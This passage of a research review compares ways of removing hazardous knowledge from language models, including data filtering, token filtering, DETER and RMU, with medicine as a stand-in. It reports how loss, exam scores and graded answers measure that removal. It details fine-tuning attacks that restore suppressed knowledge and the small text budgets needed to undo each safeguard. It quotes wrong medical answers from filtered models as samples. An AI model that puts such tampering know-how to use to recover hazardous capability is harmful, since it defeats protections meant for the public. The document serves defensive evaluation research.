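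The histogram does not show which tokens became harder. A general loss of fluency and a loss of biological facts could both push many tokens into the upper middle of the range. Roland and colleagues came closer to separating the two by subtracting the unfiltered model's loss token by token, for one sentence each on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. With the relevant module deleted, the loss rose on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", or "fission" and "scission", and hardly changed on grammatical words. They chose the sentences as illustrations, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement. An evaluator could easily run the same subtraction over a full set of passages, which would be more informative than a histogram.

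The two findings can both hold, even though one study found a broad rise and the other a concentrated one. Biology articles contain many specialist words, and if most of them become moderately harder to predict, the histogram shifts without growing a tail.

Neither analysis distinguishes removal from suppression. In Roland and colleagues' sentences, MaxEnt raised the loss on the specialist words, as filtering and GRAM did. The difference appeared only under the fine-tuning attack, which reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

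### Turning a loss into an amount of training

A model needs very little training to reduce its loss from 10 to 9, but a great deal to reduce it from 3 to 2. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert losses into the amount of ordinary training that would produce them.

One version of this measurement converts a model's loss into an equivalent amount of training text, and the researchers call the result leakage. They measured it in a separate experiment on short children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They hid some of the Spanish labels, so that part of the Spanish text trained the whole network and could leak into the parameters that survive deletion. To measure how much had leaked, they trained a series of ordinary models on all of the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted Spanish loss against the number of Spanish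 tokens. They then used this curve to convert the SGTM model's loss into a number of Spanish tokens, interpolating between the two nearest models.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. At this model size, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

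This is an appealing way to report a result because most people understand "as if it had read a million tokens" more easily than a loss of 2.15. The 0.7% figure probably shouldn't be relied on much beyond this experiment. The researchers used uncalibrated losses to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. If deletion had made Spanish words artificially improbable, the SGTM model would appear to have learned less Spanish than it had, and the true leakage would be higher. Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than biology is from medicine, let alone hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Applying the method to weapons knowledge would also require training a series of models on known amounts of it.

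The other version converts loss into computing power. Shilov and colleagues trained unfiltered models of four sizes on Wikipedia, fitted a curve relating loss to compute, and used it to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each safeguarded model's loss. On general articles, SGTM's loss corresponded to about 95% of the full compute budget. On biology, it corresponded to 1%, compared with 4–5% for the two filters. The smallest of the four models used nearly 2% of the largest one's compute, so the 1% figure is a slight extrapolation below the data used to fit the curve.

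Roland and colleagues calculate their compute ratio on the same principle, but take the curve from the training run of a single unfiltered model. A GRAM model with 200 million parameters had an average ratio of 0.69 across the technical subjects removed from it, compared with 0.01 for SGTM on biology. This does not necessarily make GRAM the weaker method, because each of those subjects made up only 0.25% of the training text, which gave the unfiltered model less opportunity to gain an advantage. The general training data also included scientific papers in the same format as the removed ones, so a model could learn how papers are written without seeing the removed subject. Such ratios can rank safeguards within a study, but comparing them across studies is close to meaningless.

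Compute ratios can also hide an increase in danger, because the risk of misuse depends on a model's absolute ability. As filtered and GRAM models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they fell further behind the unfiltered model on the subjects removed from them, measured by compute ratio. But Roland and colleagues caution that the bigger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms.

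### No answers to compare

Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark for hazardous knowledge, so they had to use loss as a proxy for capability throughout. This is the largest gap in their evidence, because the study does not show that the ability to answer biology questions recovered along with the loss. A model reaches parity when it predicts biology articles as well as the unfiltered model does, but at this size even the unfiltered model may have had little ability to answer biology questions and would probably have failed most biology exams.

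GRAM scaled the approach to 5 billion parameters but still measured recovery by loss alone. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which presents the work to a general audience, lists as a limitation that the evaluations measure next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. Roland and colleagues call loss a strong predictor of task performance but accept that loss may not fully capture it.

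The paper does include a few samples from its smallest models. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. The unfiltered model continues with a spaceship landing in the backyard. The filtered model, trained without stories about aliens, produces a little robot. GRAM produces tiny robots working in the fields, and MaxEnt has Samuel look into a humming pantry. Judging by this one story, MaxEnt removed aliens as well as the other methods did, but in the same set of experiments a short round of fine-tuning restored nearly everything it had suppressed.

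## Medicine filtered from training data: loss beside graded answers

Shilov and colleagues had no other measure to check their loss figures against, because their models were too small to answer exam questions. Rathi and Radford made that check after filtering medical text out of the training data for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested the largest models on their loss on medical papers, multiple-choice exams, and free-form answers graded by another model. Medicine is again a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and the test text is public.

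### Filtering pages and filtering words

The training data was FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels medical. The other two methods act on individual tokens. Loss masking keeps medical tokens on the page as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it replaces each one with a placeholder so that it can't serve as context.

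A token filter can catch medical content in pages about other subjects. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens. Their document classifier labels 18% of documents medical, but only half the tokens in those documents are medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical sentences in the rest.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling pages. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognizable subject. They chose 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They labelled a token medical if it activated these features strongly enough, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one of them. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce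 the labels. It uses the text both before and after each token, because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security depending on the words around it. The classifier disagrees with the labels on about 11% of tokens.

### Scoring only the relevant tokens

Rathi and Radford took the medical test text from PubMed, an archive of medical papers. They used bioRxiv preprints for biology, the nearest subject that the models were supposed to keep. For everything else, they used arXiv and PhilPapers, which cover the other sciences and philosophy. They removed off-topic documents from each set, then left off-topic tokens out of the average loss, because any fluent model can predict many of the words in a medical paper without knowing much medicine.

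Suppose 30% of the tokens in a paper are medical. One model has lost its medical knowledge, so its loss rises by 1 nat on the medical tokens and stays the same on the others. A second model is slightly worse at everything, and its loss rises by 0.3 nats on every token. Both models' average loss over the whole paper rises by 0.3 nats. The evaluator can tell them apart by averaging over the medical tokens alone, where the first model's loss rises by 1 nat and the second's by 0.3.

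Research on unfiltered models also suggests that most tokens carry little information about ability. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) compared the perplexity of individual tokens with benchmark scores across many models. The relation was close to random for most tokens, and only a small share tracked performance closely. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differ in a few key words. In its test on stereotypes, those words explained up to half of the difference in perplexity, but full stops also contributed in every model.

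Selecting tokens by subject is fairly crude. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, which may not be the tokens that give a model medical ability. *Bergson* (2026) selected training tokens by their estimated influence on a model's answers to biosecurity questions, and found that filtering them out raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for randomly chosen tokens.

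If the same classifier is used to select which tokens to remove from training and which to score, any medical vocabulary it misses stays in the training data and is left out of the test. Glarou and Jaggi raise this concern about some of their own test sets, which they built with the classifier they used for filtering. An evaluator with private passages can avoid this problem by having the experts who write the passages mark the relevant tokens.

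### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford convert loss into compute, much as Shilov and colleagues did and as Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) did in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They state the result as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of an unfiltered model with the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and 7,000-fold for token removal.

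These numbers can be converted to model sizes by assuming that training text increases in proportion to the number of parameters, as is common, so that compute grows with the square of model size. On that assumption, the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one of 22 million. Because 22 million is below the 61 million parameters of the smallest model in the main series, the 7,000 is best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

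The conversion also turns modest differences in loss into very large slowdowns. If the unfiltered model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss about 19% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss about 56% higher. Extra compute improves prediction very little at this scale, so even a moderate rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in training compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine.

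The slowdown grows with model size because adding compute lowers medical loss less for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. A developer who tested only a small filtered model would underestimate how far a large one lags behind its unfiltered counterpart.

### The same models on exams and in free answers

Before testing the models on medicine, Rathi and Radford trained them on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reading comprehension, school science and everyday reasoning. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds rose from 23% to 66%, so the models had learned how to take such a test. The filtered models still scored near chance on two medical exams, MedMCQA (which draws on Indian medical entrance exams) and MedQA-USMLE (which draws on the United States licensing exam). Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects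 outside science.

To test free-form answers, the researchers trained the models on 460,000 chat examples and then asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, graded each reply separately for factual correctness, relevance and coherence.

The models' replies show the effects of filtering more clearly than the scores do. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model answered that it comes from food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*. The document-filtered model also gave food as the source, but listed *Salmonella* and a fungal toxin among the causes. The loss-masking model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the token-removal model described botulism as the result of cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from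 Covid, all three filtered models answered as if "cold" referred to temperature.

| Measure, 1.8B models | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown implied by medical loss | about 30-fold | 7,000-fold (token removal) |
| MedMCQA | near chance | near chance |
| MedQA-USMLE | near chance | near chance, and below document filtering |
| Correct free answers | fewer than unfiltered | up to 10 or 20 times fewer than unfiltered |

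The last entry contains two numbers because the paper reports the drop in correctness as up to tenfold in the main text and up to twentyfold in the caption of the figure that plots it. Ratios are unstable when one of the scores is close to zero. If the unfiltered model got 40 answers in 100 right, a tenfold drop would leave 4 and a twentyfold drop would leave 2. The ranking is the same either way, but the exact factor is unreliable.

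All three measures rank the unfiltered model first, the document-filtered model second and the token-filtered model last. This agreement is encouraging for a likelihood test but only weak evidence of a correlation. Two measures that ranked three kinds of model at random would agree one time in six, and most people would have predicted this order.

The measures agree much less about how far apart the methods are. By loss, token removal set the model back more than 200 times as far as document filtering did. MedMCQA couldn't show that difference because both methods left the models near chance. Once a model is guessing, its score can't fall much further, but its loss can keep rising. The exams confirm that document filtering removed most of the medical knowledge needed to pass them, but they can't confirm that token removal went much further. The graded answers do support a further drop, but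 one far smaller than the slowdown would suggest.

Graded correctness doesn't measure only medical knowledge either. Under the grader's instructions, a reply can count as correct without answering the question, so a true statement about something else would pass. Token filtering also lowered coherence and relevance about threefold, so some of the lost correctness may come from poor writing about medicine rather than missing knowledge, though the two are related. The same models did almost as well as the unfiltered one on general requests, so the damage was confined to medicine.

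### A high loss by construction

Rathi and Radford warn that loss masking directly affects the quantity they measure. It excludes medical tokens from the training loss, and the test measures the loss on medical tokens. A model could in principle learn medical facts from the tokens it reads as context and still give medical words low probabilities, because it was never trained to predict them. Its high loss would then partly reflect that lack of training rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The problem is weaker with token removal, which also doesn't train the model to predict medical words but keeps it from reading them.

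This is why the exams matter more than their low resolution suggests. To answer, a model only has to output a letter, which no medical filter would mask. A model that had learned medicine from context should therefore have scored above chance, and the filtered models didn't. But they still had to connect medical words in the question with those in the options, which may be difficult for a model never trained to predict such words.

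Rathi and Radford also ran the exams on the base models, without the answer letters. For each question, they computed the loss of every answer option given the question and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The results were about the same. Filtered models scored near chance on medicine, with lower scores after token filtering than after document filtering. This method compares medical answers with one another, so a filter that made all medical words equally improbable would not by itself change which option has the lowest loss. The logit calibration that Shilov and colleagues used addresses the same concern by correcting the probabilities before the evaluator measures the loss.

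Rathi and Radford also found evidence in the models' internal activations. They trained simple classifiers on activations from 61-million-parameter models to recognize a text's subject. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical text about equally well in filtered and unfiltered models. But they were substantially worse at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers in token-filtered models than in unfiltered or document-filtered ones. The token-filtered models seem to represent medicine as a single unfamiliar subject with little detail. This result doesn't depend on the probability of any medical word, so it supports the view that token filtering left real gaps in knowledge.

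The researchers could compare loss with exams and graded answers only in the largest models. The smaller ones did no better than guessing on the benchmarks, so the researchers had to rely on loss. For example, they used it to measure the effect of starting to filter late. In models of up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective in terms of compute. Loss has the advantage of working on models too small for exams, but the evidence that it measures medical knowledge comes from one model size, and the researchers used it at several others.

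### After fine-tuning, only the loss

For the tampering test, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models, and a model unlearned with RMU, on PubMed papers until their medical loss matched the unfiltered model's. For each model they used the learning rate that reached that loss soonest. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many.

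Before the attack, RMU had by far the highest medical loss of the safeguards, at 10.73, three times that of token removal. The tokenizer has about 100,000 entries, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 11.5. RMU had made the model almost as bad at predicting medical text as random guessing. A couple of fine-tuning steps reversed most of that. An evaluator who ranked the safeguards by their loss at release would have put RMU first, although it was the easiest to undo.

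The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RMU. The researchers used RMU to disrupt the model on PubMed documents while preserving it on books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old works such as novels. Nothing preserved the model's general ability to read scientific prose. Part of the enormous starting loss could therefore have come from damage to that ability, which training on any research paper would help to restore. That would explain the steep initial drop in loss, but not why RMU reached parity soonest.

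The size of token removal's advantage also varies between studies. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token removal required almost nine times as many tokens to reach parity as document filtering. When Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison at about a billion parameters, it required only 2.2 times as many. They trained smaller models with a different optimizer and their own classifiers, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Token removal required more tokens than document filtering in both studies, so the existence of its advantage seems better established than the size.

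Rathi and Radford measured this recovery only by loss. They gave the models no exams after the attack and had no answers graded, and the appendices add loss curves and fine-tuning settings but no such tests. Their evidence that the three measures agree therefore comes only from models that had not been attacked. A filtered model whose loss on PubMed has returned to the unfiltered level may still be unable to answer medical questions.

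Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that recovering the likelihood of medical text often doesn't recover the likelihood of correct medical answers. They measured answer likelihood, the loss on the correct answer to a question, before the attack and again once PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. A token-filtered model with 521 million parameters reached that parity after 180,000 tokens, or between four and five fine-tuning steps. Its loss on correct medical answers began 2.64 above the unfiltered model's and was still 2.34 above it at parity, so the attacker had recovered only 11% of the answer likelihood when passage likelihood had fully recovered.

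That little text can probably teach a model how PubMed papers are worded, but not much medicine. The unfiltered model's loss on PubMed was measured without fine-tuning, which makes it easier for the filtered model to match. Fine-tuning on papers may also have made the filtered model slightly worse at the question-and-answer format, since its loss on answers about non-medical subjects rose by 0.16 over the same steps. If that effect hid an equal amount of medical recovery, the recovered fraction would be about 17% instead of 11%, still far from parity.

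## Medicine suppressed during pretraining: high starting loss and slow recovery

The token-filtered model that regained its PubMed loss but not its ability to answer medical questions was a baseline in Glarou and Jaggi's study. Their method, DETER, trains a model on a filtered corpus and, at regular intervals, takes a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents, which makes their text less probable. The resulting models start with a very high medical loss and recover slowly. A high starting loss doesn't reliably predict slow recovery, though, because other models in the same study also started high and recovered almost at once.

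### One step backwards in every fifty

The training text is FineWeb-Edu, as in Rathi and Radford's study. Glarou and Jaggi use a classifier to rank the documents by medical content, then remove the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens are gone. On labelled test documents, this deliberately wide cut catches 99% of the medical ones, but more than half of what it removes is not medical.

Gradient ascent needs a narrower selection because every harmless document selected trains the model against ordinary text. Glarou and Jaggi therefore use only the documents that make up the top 5% of tokens. At that threshold, 94% of the selected test documents are medical, though the selection misses about half of all medical documents.

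The model trains on the remaining 80% of the corpus. Every 50 steps, it takes one suppression step on a batch of medical text, with five times the usual learning rate (three times in the largest model). The suppression steps add about 2% to the compute. Unlike most unlearning methods, DETER does not penalize changes in the model's predictions on other text, because the ordinary training between suppression steps already protects general ability.

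Glarou and Jaggi trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and compared DETER with document filtering alone, token filtering and RMU. They applied RMU to the filtered model as a second safeguard, with as much medical text as DETER used. Rathi and Radford had instead tested RMU as an alternative to filtering and found it easier to undo.

### Two million tokens instead of a hundred thousand

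As in Rathi and Radford's attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model on PubMed papers until its PubMed loss matches the unfiltered model's, using the learning rate that gets there soonest. The best rate always lay inside the range that Glarou and Jaggi searched, so a wider search would probably not have made the attack much faster. The attacker's optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is Muon, which was also used to train the main models. Attacking those models with AdamW, a more common optimizer, was slower.

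The table gives the results at 1.03 billion parameters. The answer-loss column shows how much each model's loss on correct medical answers exceeded the unfiltered model's before the attack.

| Safeguard, 1.03B parameters | Medical answer loss before attack | PubMed tokens to parity | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | 0.10 million | 1.00 |
| RMU on the filtered model | +4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
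| Token filtering | +3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| DETER | +4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

The attacker needs about 51 fine-tuning steps to undo DETER and only two or three to undo filtering. The ratio of about 20 is therefore imprecise, since one more step for the filtered model would have lowered it to about 15. But DETER takes more steps to undo than filtering at every model size, and the ratio grows from 3.05 at 113 million parameters to 4.07, 13.53 and finally 20.36. RMU's ratio stays between 1.34 and 1.47.

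A ratio this far above 1 suggests that DETER makes the model harder to teach. It probably doesn't mean that DETER removed 20 times as much knowledge, because the filtered model had already seen very little medicine and had little left to remove. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the model is harder to teach because less medical knowledge remains or because it organizes its internal representations differently.

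The timing of the suppression matters a great deal. When gradient ascent on the same medical documents was applied to the finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, the attacker needed only about 1.06 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. This version did include a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text.

DETER moderately worsens performance on other subjects. At 1.03 billion parameters, its loss was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's on ordinary web text and 0.59 higher on correct answers to biology questions. The increase on biology answers was 0.44 for filtering alone and 1.13 for RMU.

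### Starting loss against resistance

At 521 million parameters, RMU raised medical answer loss slightly more than DETER did (5.10 versus 4.79), but it was much easier to undo. Undoing RMU took 1.40 times as many tokens as undoing filtering, and undoing DETER took 13.53 times as many. An evaluator with only the loss increases would therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order. The same is true at 1.03 billion parameters, as the table above shows.

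Passage likelihood does better on this pair, putting the two models in the right order. Before the attack, the 521-million-parameter RMU model's loss on PubMed text was 3.28 above the unfiltered model's, and the DETER model's was 11.10 above. But a higher starting loss did not go with slower recovery across model sizes. At 1.03 billion parameters, DETER's starting PubMed loss was lower, at 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, yet the attacker needed more tokens to undo it.

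A cleaner comparison changes only one detail of the optimizer. Optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and use these averages, called the optimizer state, to determine the direction and size of each update. DETER keeps separate states for ordinary training and for suppression, but Glarou and Jaggi also trained models in which the two shared a single state.

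| Model | Optimizer state | PubMed loss before attack | Biology loss before attack | Tokens to parity relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M, Muon | separate | +0.47 | +0.57 | 1.66 |
| 113M, Muon | shared | +10.99 | +25.60 | 1.62 |
| 113M, AdamW | separate | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93 |
| 113M, AdamW | shared | +13.83 | +14.13 | 1.79 |
| 224M, AdamW | separate | +8.11 | +2.02 | 3.35 |
| 224M, AdamW | shared | +25.23 | +54.10 | 2.47 |

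At 113 million parameters with AdamW, sharing the state widened the gap between the model's starting medical loss and the unfiltered model's from 0.75 to 13.83, but did not make the model harder to attack. The difference between 1.93 and 1.79 is about one fine-tuning step in a single run, so the two models are best regarded as equally resistant. At 224 million parameters, the shared-state model started with a loss 17 nats higher, but its suppression was clearly easier to undo, even though Glarou and Jaggi had set its suppression learning rate higher.

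Models can also start with the same loss but learn at different speeds when fine-tuned. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had therefore kept something useful for learning Korean that no longer showed in its predictions.

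### Why the extra loss disappears so quickly

Glarou and Jaggi report that nearly all the extra medical loss from sharing optimizer state disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. The size of the loss suggests that it fell quickly because training had pushed the correct tokens' probabilities extremely low. The shared-state model's starting loss was 13.83, which is worse than uniform guessing. Uniform guessing would give that loss only with a vocabulary of about a million entries, roughly ten times as many as Rathi and Radford's tokenizer has. A model that merely lacks medical knowledge should do far better than uniform guessing, because it can still predict common words and grammar.

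A shared state makes such overshooting easier. After a suppression step, the running average still contains part of the medical gradient, so the next ordinary steps keep raising the medical loss for a while. In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) studied the same kind of interference in image classifiers and found that the gradients for forgetting were much larger than those for retaining and almost uncorrelated with them. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the worst-case variance of the weights is no larger with separate averages than with a shared one.

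Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* that it gives more weight to less probable tokens. Lowering a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises its loss from 6.9 to 20.7 nats, although the model would almost never produce the token in either case. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, the output layer kept changing after the effects on other layers had faded. They interpret this as a rescaling that raises the loss further.

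If a crude change of this kind suppresses many medical tokens at once, fine-tuning can reverse it quickly. The attacker's gradients are also largest for the least probable tokens, and most of these gradients point in the same direction. This explanation is an inference, because Glarou and Jaggi did not examine which weights caused the extra loss. Some extreme suppression may still be useful. They tested a version of gradient ascent that stops suppressing a token once its probability falls below what a uniform guess would give it, and this version gave less resistance for the same increase in general loss.

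Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, give a mathematical reason why starting loss can't settle the matter alone. They add up a model's excess loss over the whole course of relearning and call the total the relearning convergence delay. For a convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest level) and plain gradient descent, they prove that

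delay ≤ condition number × (starting loss − lowest achievable loss)

The condition number is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest at the starting point. When it is large, gradient descent makes slow progress in the flat directions. The number of steps needed therefore depends on both the starting gap and the condition number. A gap of 14 nats that halves at every step falls below 0.5 nats after five steps, whereas a gap of 1 nat that shrinks by 5% per step takes 14 steps. A language model's loss is not convex and the theorem gives only an upper limit, so the theorem explains how starting loss and resistance can differ but doesn't predict either.

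An evaluator who reports loss only before tampering can therefore make a weak safeguard look excellent, even when the test passages are private. DETER's suppression steps used web pages but still raised the loss on PubMed papers by many nats, so suppression trained on public hazardous text would probably also raise the loss on unpublished passages.

### Medical answers when the passages are back at parity

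Glarou and Jaggi also measured medical answer loss at the first checkpoint where each model's PubMed loss reached parity. The table shows the results at 521 million parameters, again relative to the unfiltered model.

| Safeguard, 521M parameters | Medical answer loss before attack | Medical answer loss at PubMed parity | Answers on other subjects, before → at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 | +0.06 → +0.15 |
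| RMU on the filtered model | +5.35 | +1.63 | +0.24 → +0.16 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 | +0.15 → +0.31 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 | +0.28 → +0.71 |

The starting losses for RMU and DETER differ slightly from the 5.10 and 4.79 above because they come from the final checkpoints, while the earlier figures are averages over four late checkpoints. On the final checkpoints, the two safeguards have almost the same starting loss.

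All four models have fully recovered by passage likelihood, but none has by answer likelihood. A gap of 1.54 nats means the filtered model gives each token of a correct answer, on average, a probability nearly five times lower than the unfiltered model does. For DETER and token filtering, the factor is about ten. At all three sizes that Glarou and Jaggi tested this way, the filtered model's answer loss rose slightly during the attack, even though medical papers became much easier to predict.

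RMU's answer loss fell steeply and ended close to the filtered model's, because the attack had removed most of what RMU added to that model. The recovered fraction is about 70% for RMU, 56% for DETER, 11% for token filtering and negative for the filtered model. But the filtered model ends with the smallest remaining gap of the four. Its fraction is low because its answer loss started low, so ranking the safeguards by recovered fraction would be misleading here.

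Part of the remaining gap may again come from the question-and-answer format, since DETER's loss on answers about other subjects rose by 0.43 during its much longer fine-tuning. Subtracting each model's gap on other subjects from its medical gap at parity gives a rough correction, which leaves 1.39 for filtering, 1.47 for RMU, 2.03 for token filtering and 1.61 for DETER. After this correction, DETER is only slightly ahead of filtering at 521 million parameters but clearly ahead at 113 and 224 million. Fine-tuning the unfiltered model on the same papers and measuring its answer loss too would be a better control.

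RMU's PubMed loss dropped steeply and approached the filtered model's, and its medical answer loss returned to the filtered model's level early in the attack. Both of DETER's losses fell gradually. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models to 8 million and 16 million tokens, five to eight times what DETER needed for parity. By the end, DETER's medical answer loss matched token filtering's but was still above the filtered model's, by a wider margin in the larger model.

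Partly lowering a model's loss on documents may not be enough for it to answer questions about them well. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024), models trained on documents containing new facts kept getting better at answering questions about them until the documents' perplexity approached one, meaning the models could predict almost every word. A single pass over two million tokens of PubMed text is much lighter training.

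None of these curves shows whether a model could answer a medical question. Glarou and Jaggi did not generate or grade any answers, and they measured the loss on correct answers without comparing it with the loss on wrong ones. If fine-tuning made correct and incorrect answers more likely by the same amount, the curve would fall even though the model was no better at telling them apart. MedQuAD, one of the four medical question sets, also has long prose answers, where much of the loss depends on wording. Glarou and Jaggi chose answer loss because models this small can score near chance on accuracy. Even the unfiltered model may therefore have answered few of the questions correctly. If so, matching it would not have meant much practical ability.

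### One training run and a small attack

Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. They repeated the main attacks with three random seeds, but the seeds change only the order of the PubMed text. Another pretraining run might give DETER a somewhat different ratio, and the jump from 4.07 to 13.53 between 224 and 521 million parameters could be partly due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between DETER and RMU, because that gap is large and consistent across model sizes.

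The experiments with the largest model, at 1.03 billion parameters, also used weaker DETER suppression and stricter token filtering to keep general performance comparable. Not every kind of attack was tested, and an attacker who added medical questions and answers to the papers might recover the answers sooner.

The experiments use medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and the trends may not hold for actual hazardous knowledge or for bigger models. The attack budgets are small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens that undo DETER are about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text, or about 300 research papers if each has 7,000 tokens. The 0.10 million that undo filtering are about 15 papers. One person can collect 300 medical papers in an afternoon, but finding that much relevant text on a narrow hazardous subject might be hard. The experiments do not test this.

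## Invented authors: likelihood compared with generated answers after unlearning

Glarou and Jaggi measured how probable correct medical answers were, but they never had a model write an answer. Several research teams have scored unlearned models on both likelihood and generated answers, and asked which score better reflects what a model knows. Most of this work uses facts about invented authors.

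### Facts with only one source

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented authors so that the source of a model's knowledge is known, whereas nobody can say exactly where a model learned that contaminated food causes botulism. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and a model can learn these facts only if someone trains it on them. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 produced authors born mostly in the 1970s, with many book titles that used words such as "echoes", "tides" and "whispers". Another model might have guessed these details, so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

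To use the benchmark, a researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs and then applies unlearning to the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The researcher also fine-tunes a fresh copy of the starting model on only the pairs about the remaining authors. This copy, called the retain model, was never trained on the facts to be forgotten, so it serves as the reference for complete removal. Training the retain model takes only a short round of fine-tuning, which helps explain why TOFU remains popular. *TULIP* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, still uses TOFU.

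### Several scores for the same answer

The reference answer to a TOFU question about Carmen Montenegro's main genre is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." An evaluator can score a model on this answer in several ways.

Probability is the answer likelihood, corrected for the number of tokens N in the answer:

probability = p(answer | question)^(1/N) = exp(−loss)

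Perplexity is the inverse of this number. ROUGE-L recall instead scores an answer that the model writes itself. It finds the longest series of words that the written answer shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily side by side:

ROUGE-L recall = shared words in order / words in the reference

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, also used two scores for verbatim memory. Exact memorization gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every position and counts how often its most probable next token is the right one. Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer the evaluator has to supply before the model finishes it word for word:

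exact memorization = correctly predicted tokens / N

extraction strength = 1 − (shortest sufficient opening / N)

Suppose each word of the Montenegro answer is one token, and two models both give each of its first eight words a probability of 0.95. One model encodes the genre and gives "Historical" and "Fiction" 0.9 each. The other encodes only how such answers are worded. Its most likely next word is "Romance", and it gives "Historical" 0.05, but it gives "Fiction" 0.9 once "Historical" is in place.

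| Score | Model that knows the genre | Model that knows only the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Exact memorization | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Extraction strength | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The second model gets the only fact in the answer wrong and still has a ROUGE score of 0.8, because it reproduces eight of the ten words. Real models can also score well above zero without knowing the facts. Llama 2 7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on TOFU before any training on the invented authors, and 0.98 after it. Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, went from 0.44 to 0.87.

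Maini and colleagues point out that unlearning can make the correct answer less probable while leaving it more probable than any other, so the model still writes it and ROUGE stays high. ROUGE can also fall while the probability of the correct answer holds steady. One of their unlearned models began a plausible sentence about an author's next project and then repeated the word "running". Repetition like this lowers word overlap, which ROUGE measures, but it may not lower the probability of the correct answer, because the evaluator supplies the correct preceding words at every step.

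To separate knowledge from wording, Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio. GPT-4 paraphrased each correct answer and wrote five wrong answers in a similar form, such as one that makes Montenegro's genre romance. The truth ratio compares their probabilities, each corrected for length:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased correct answer

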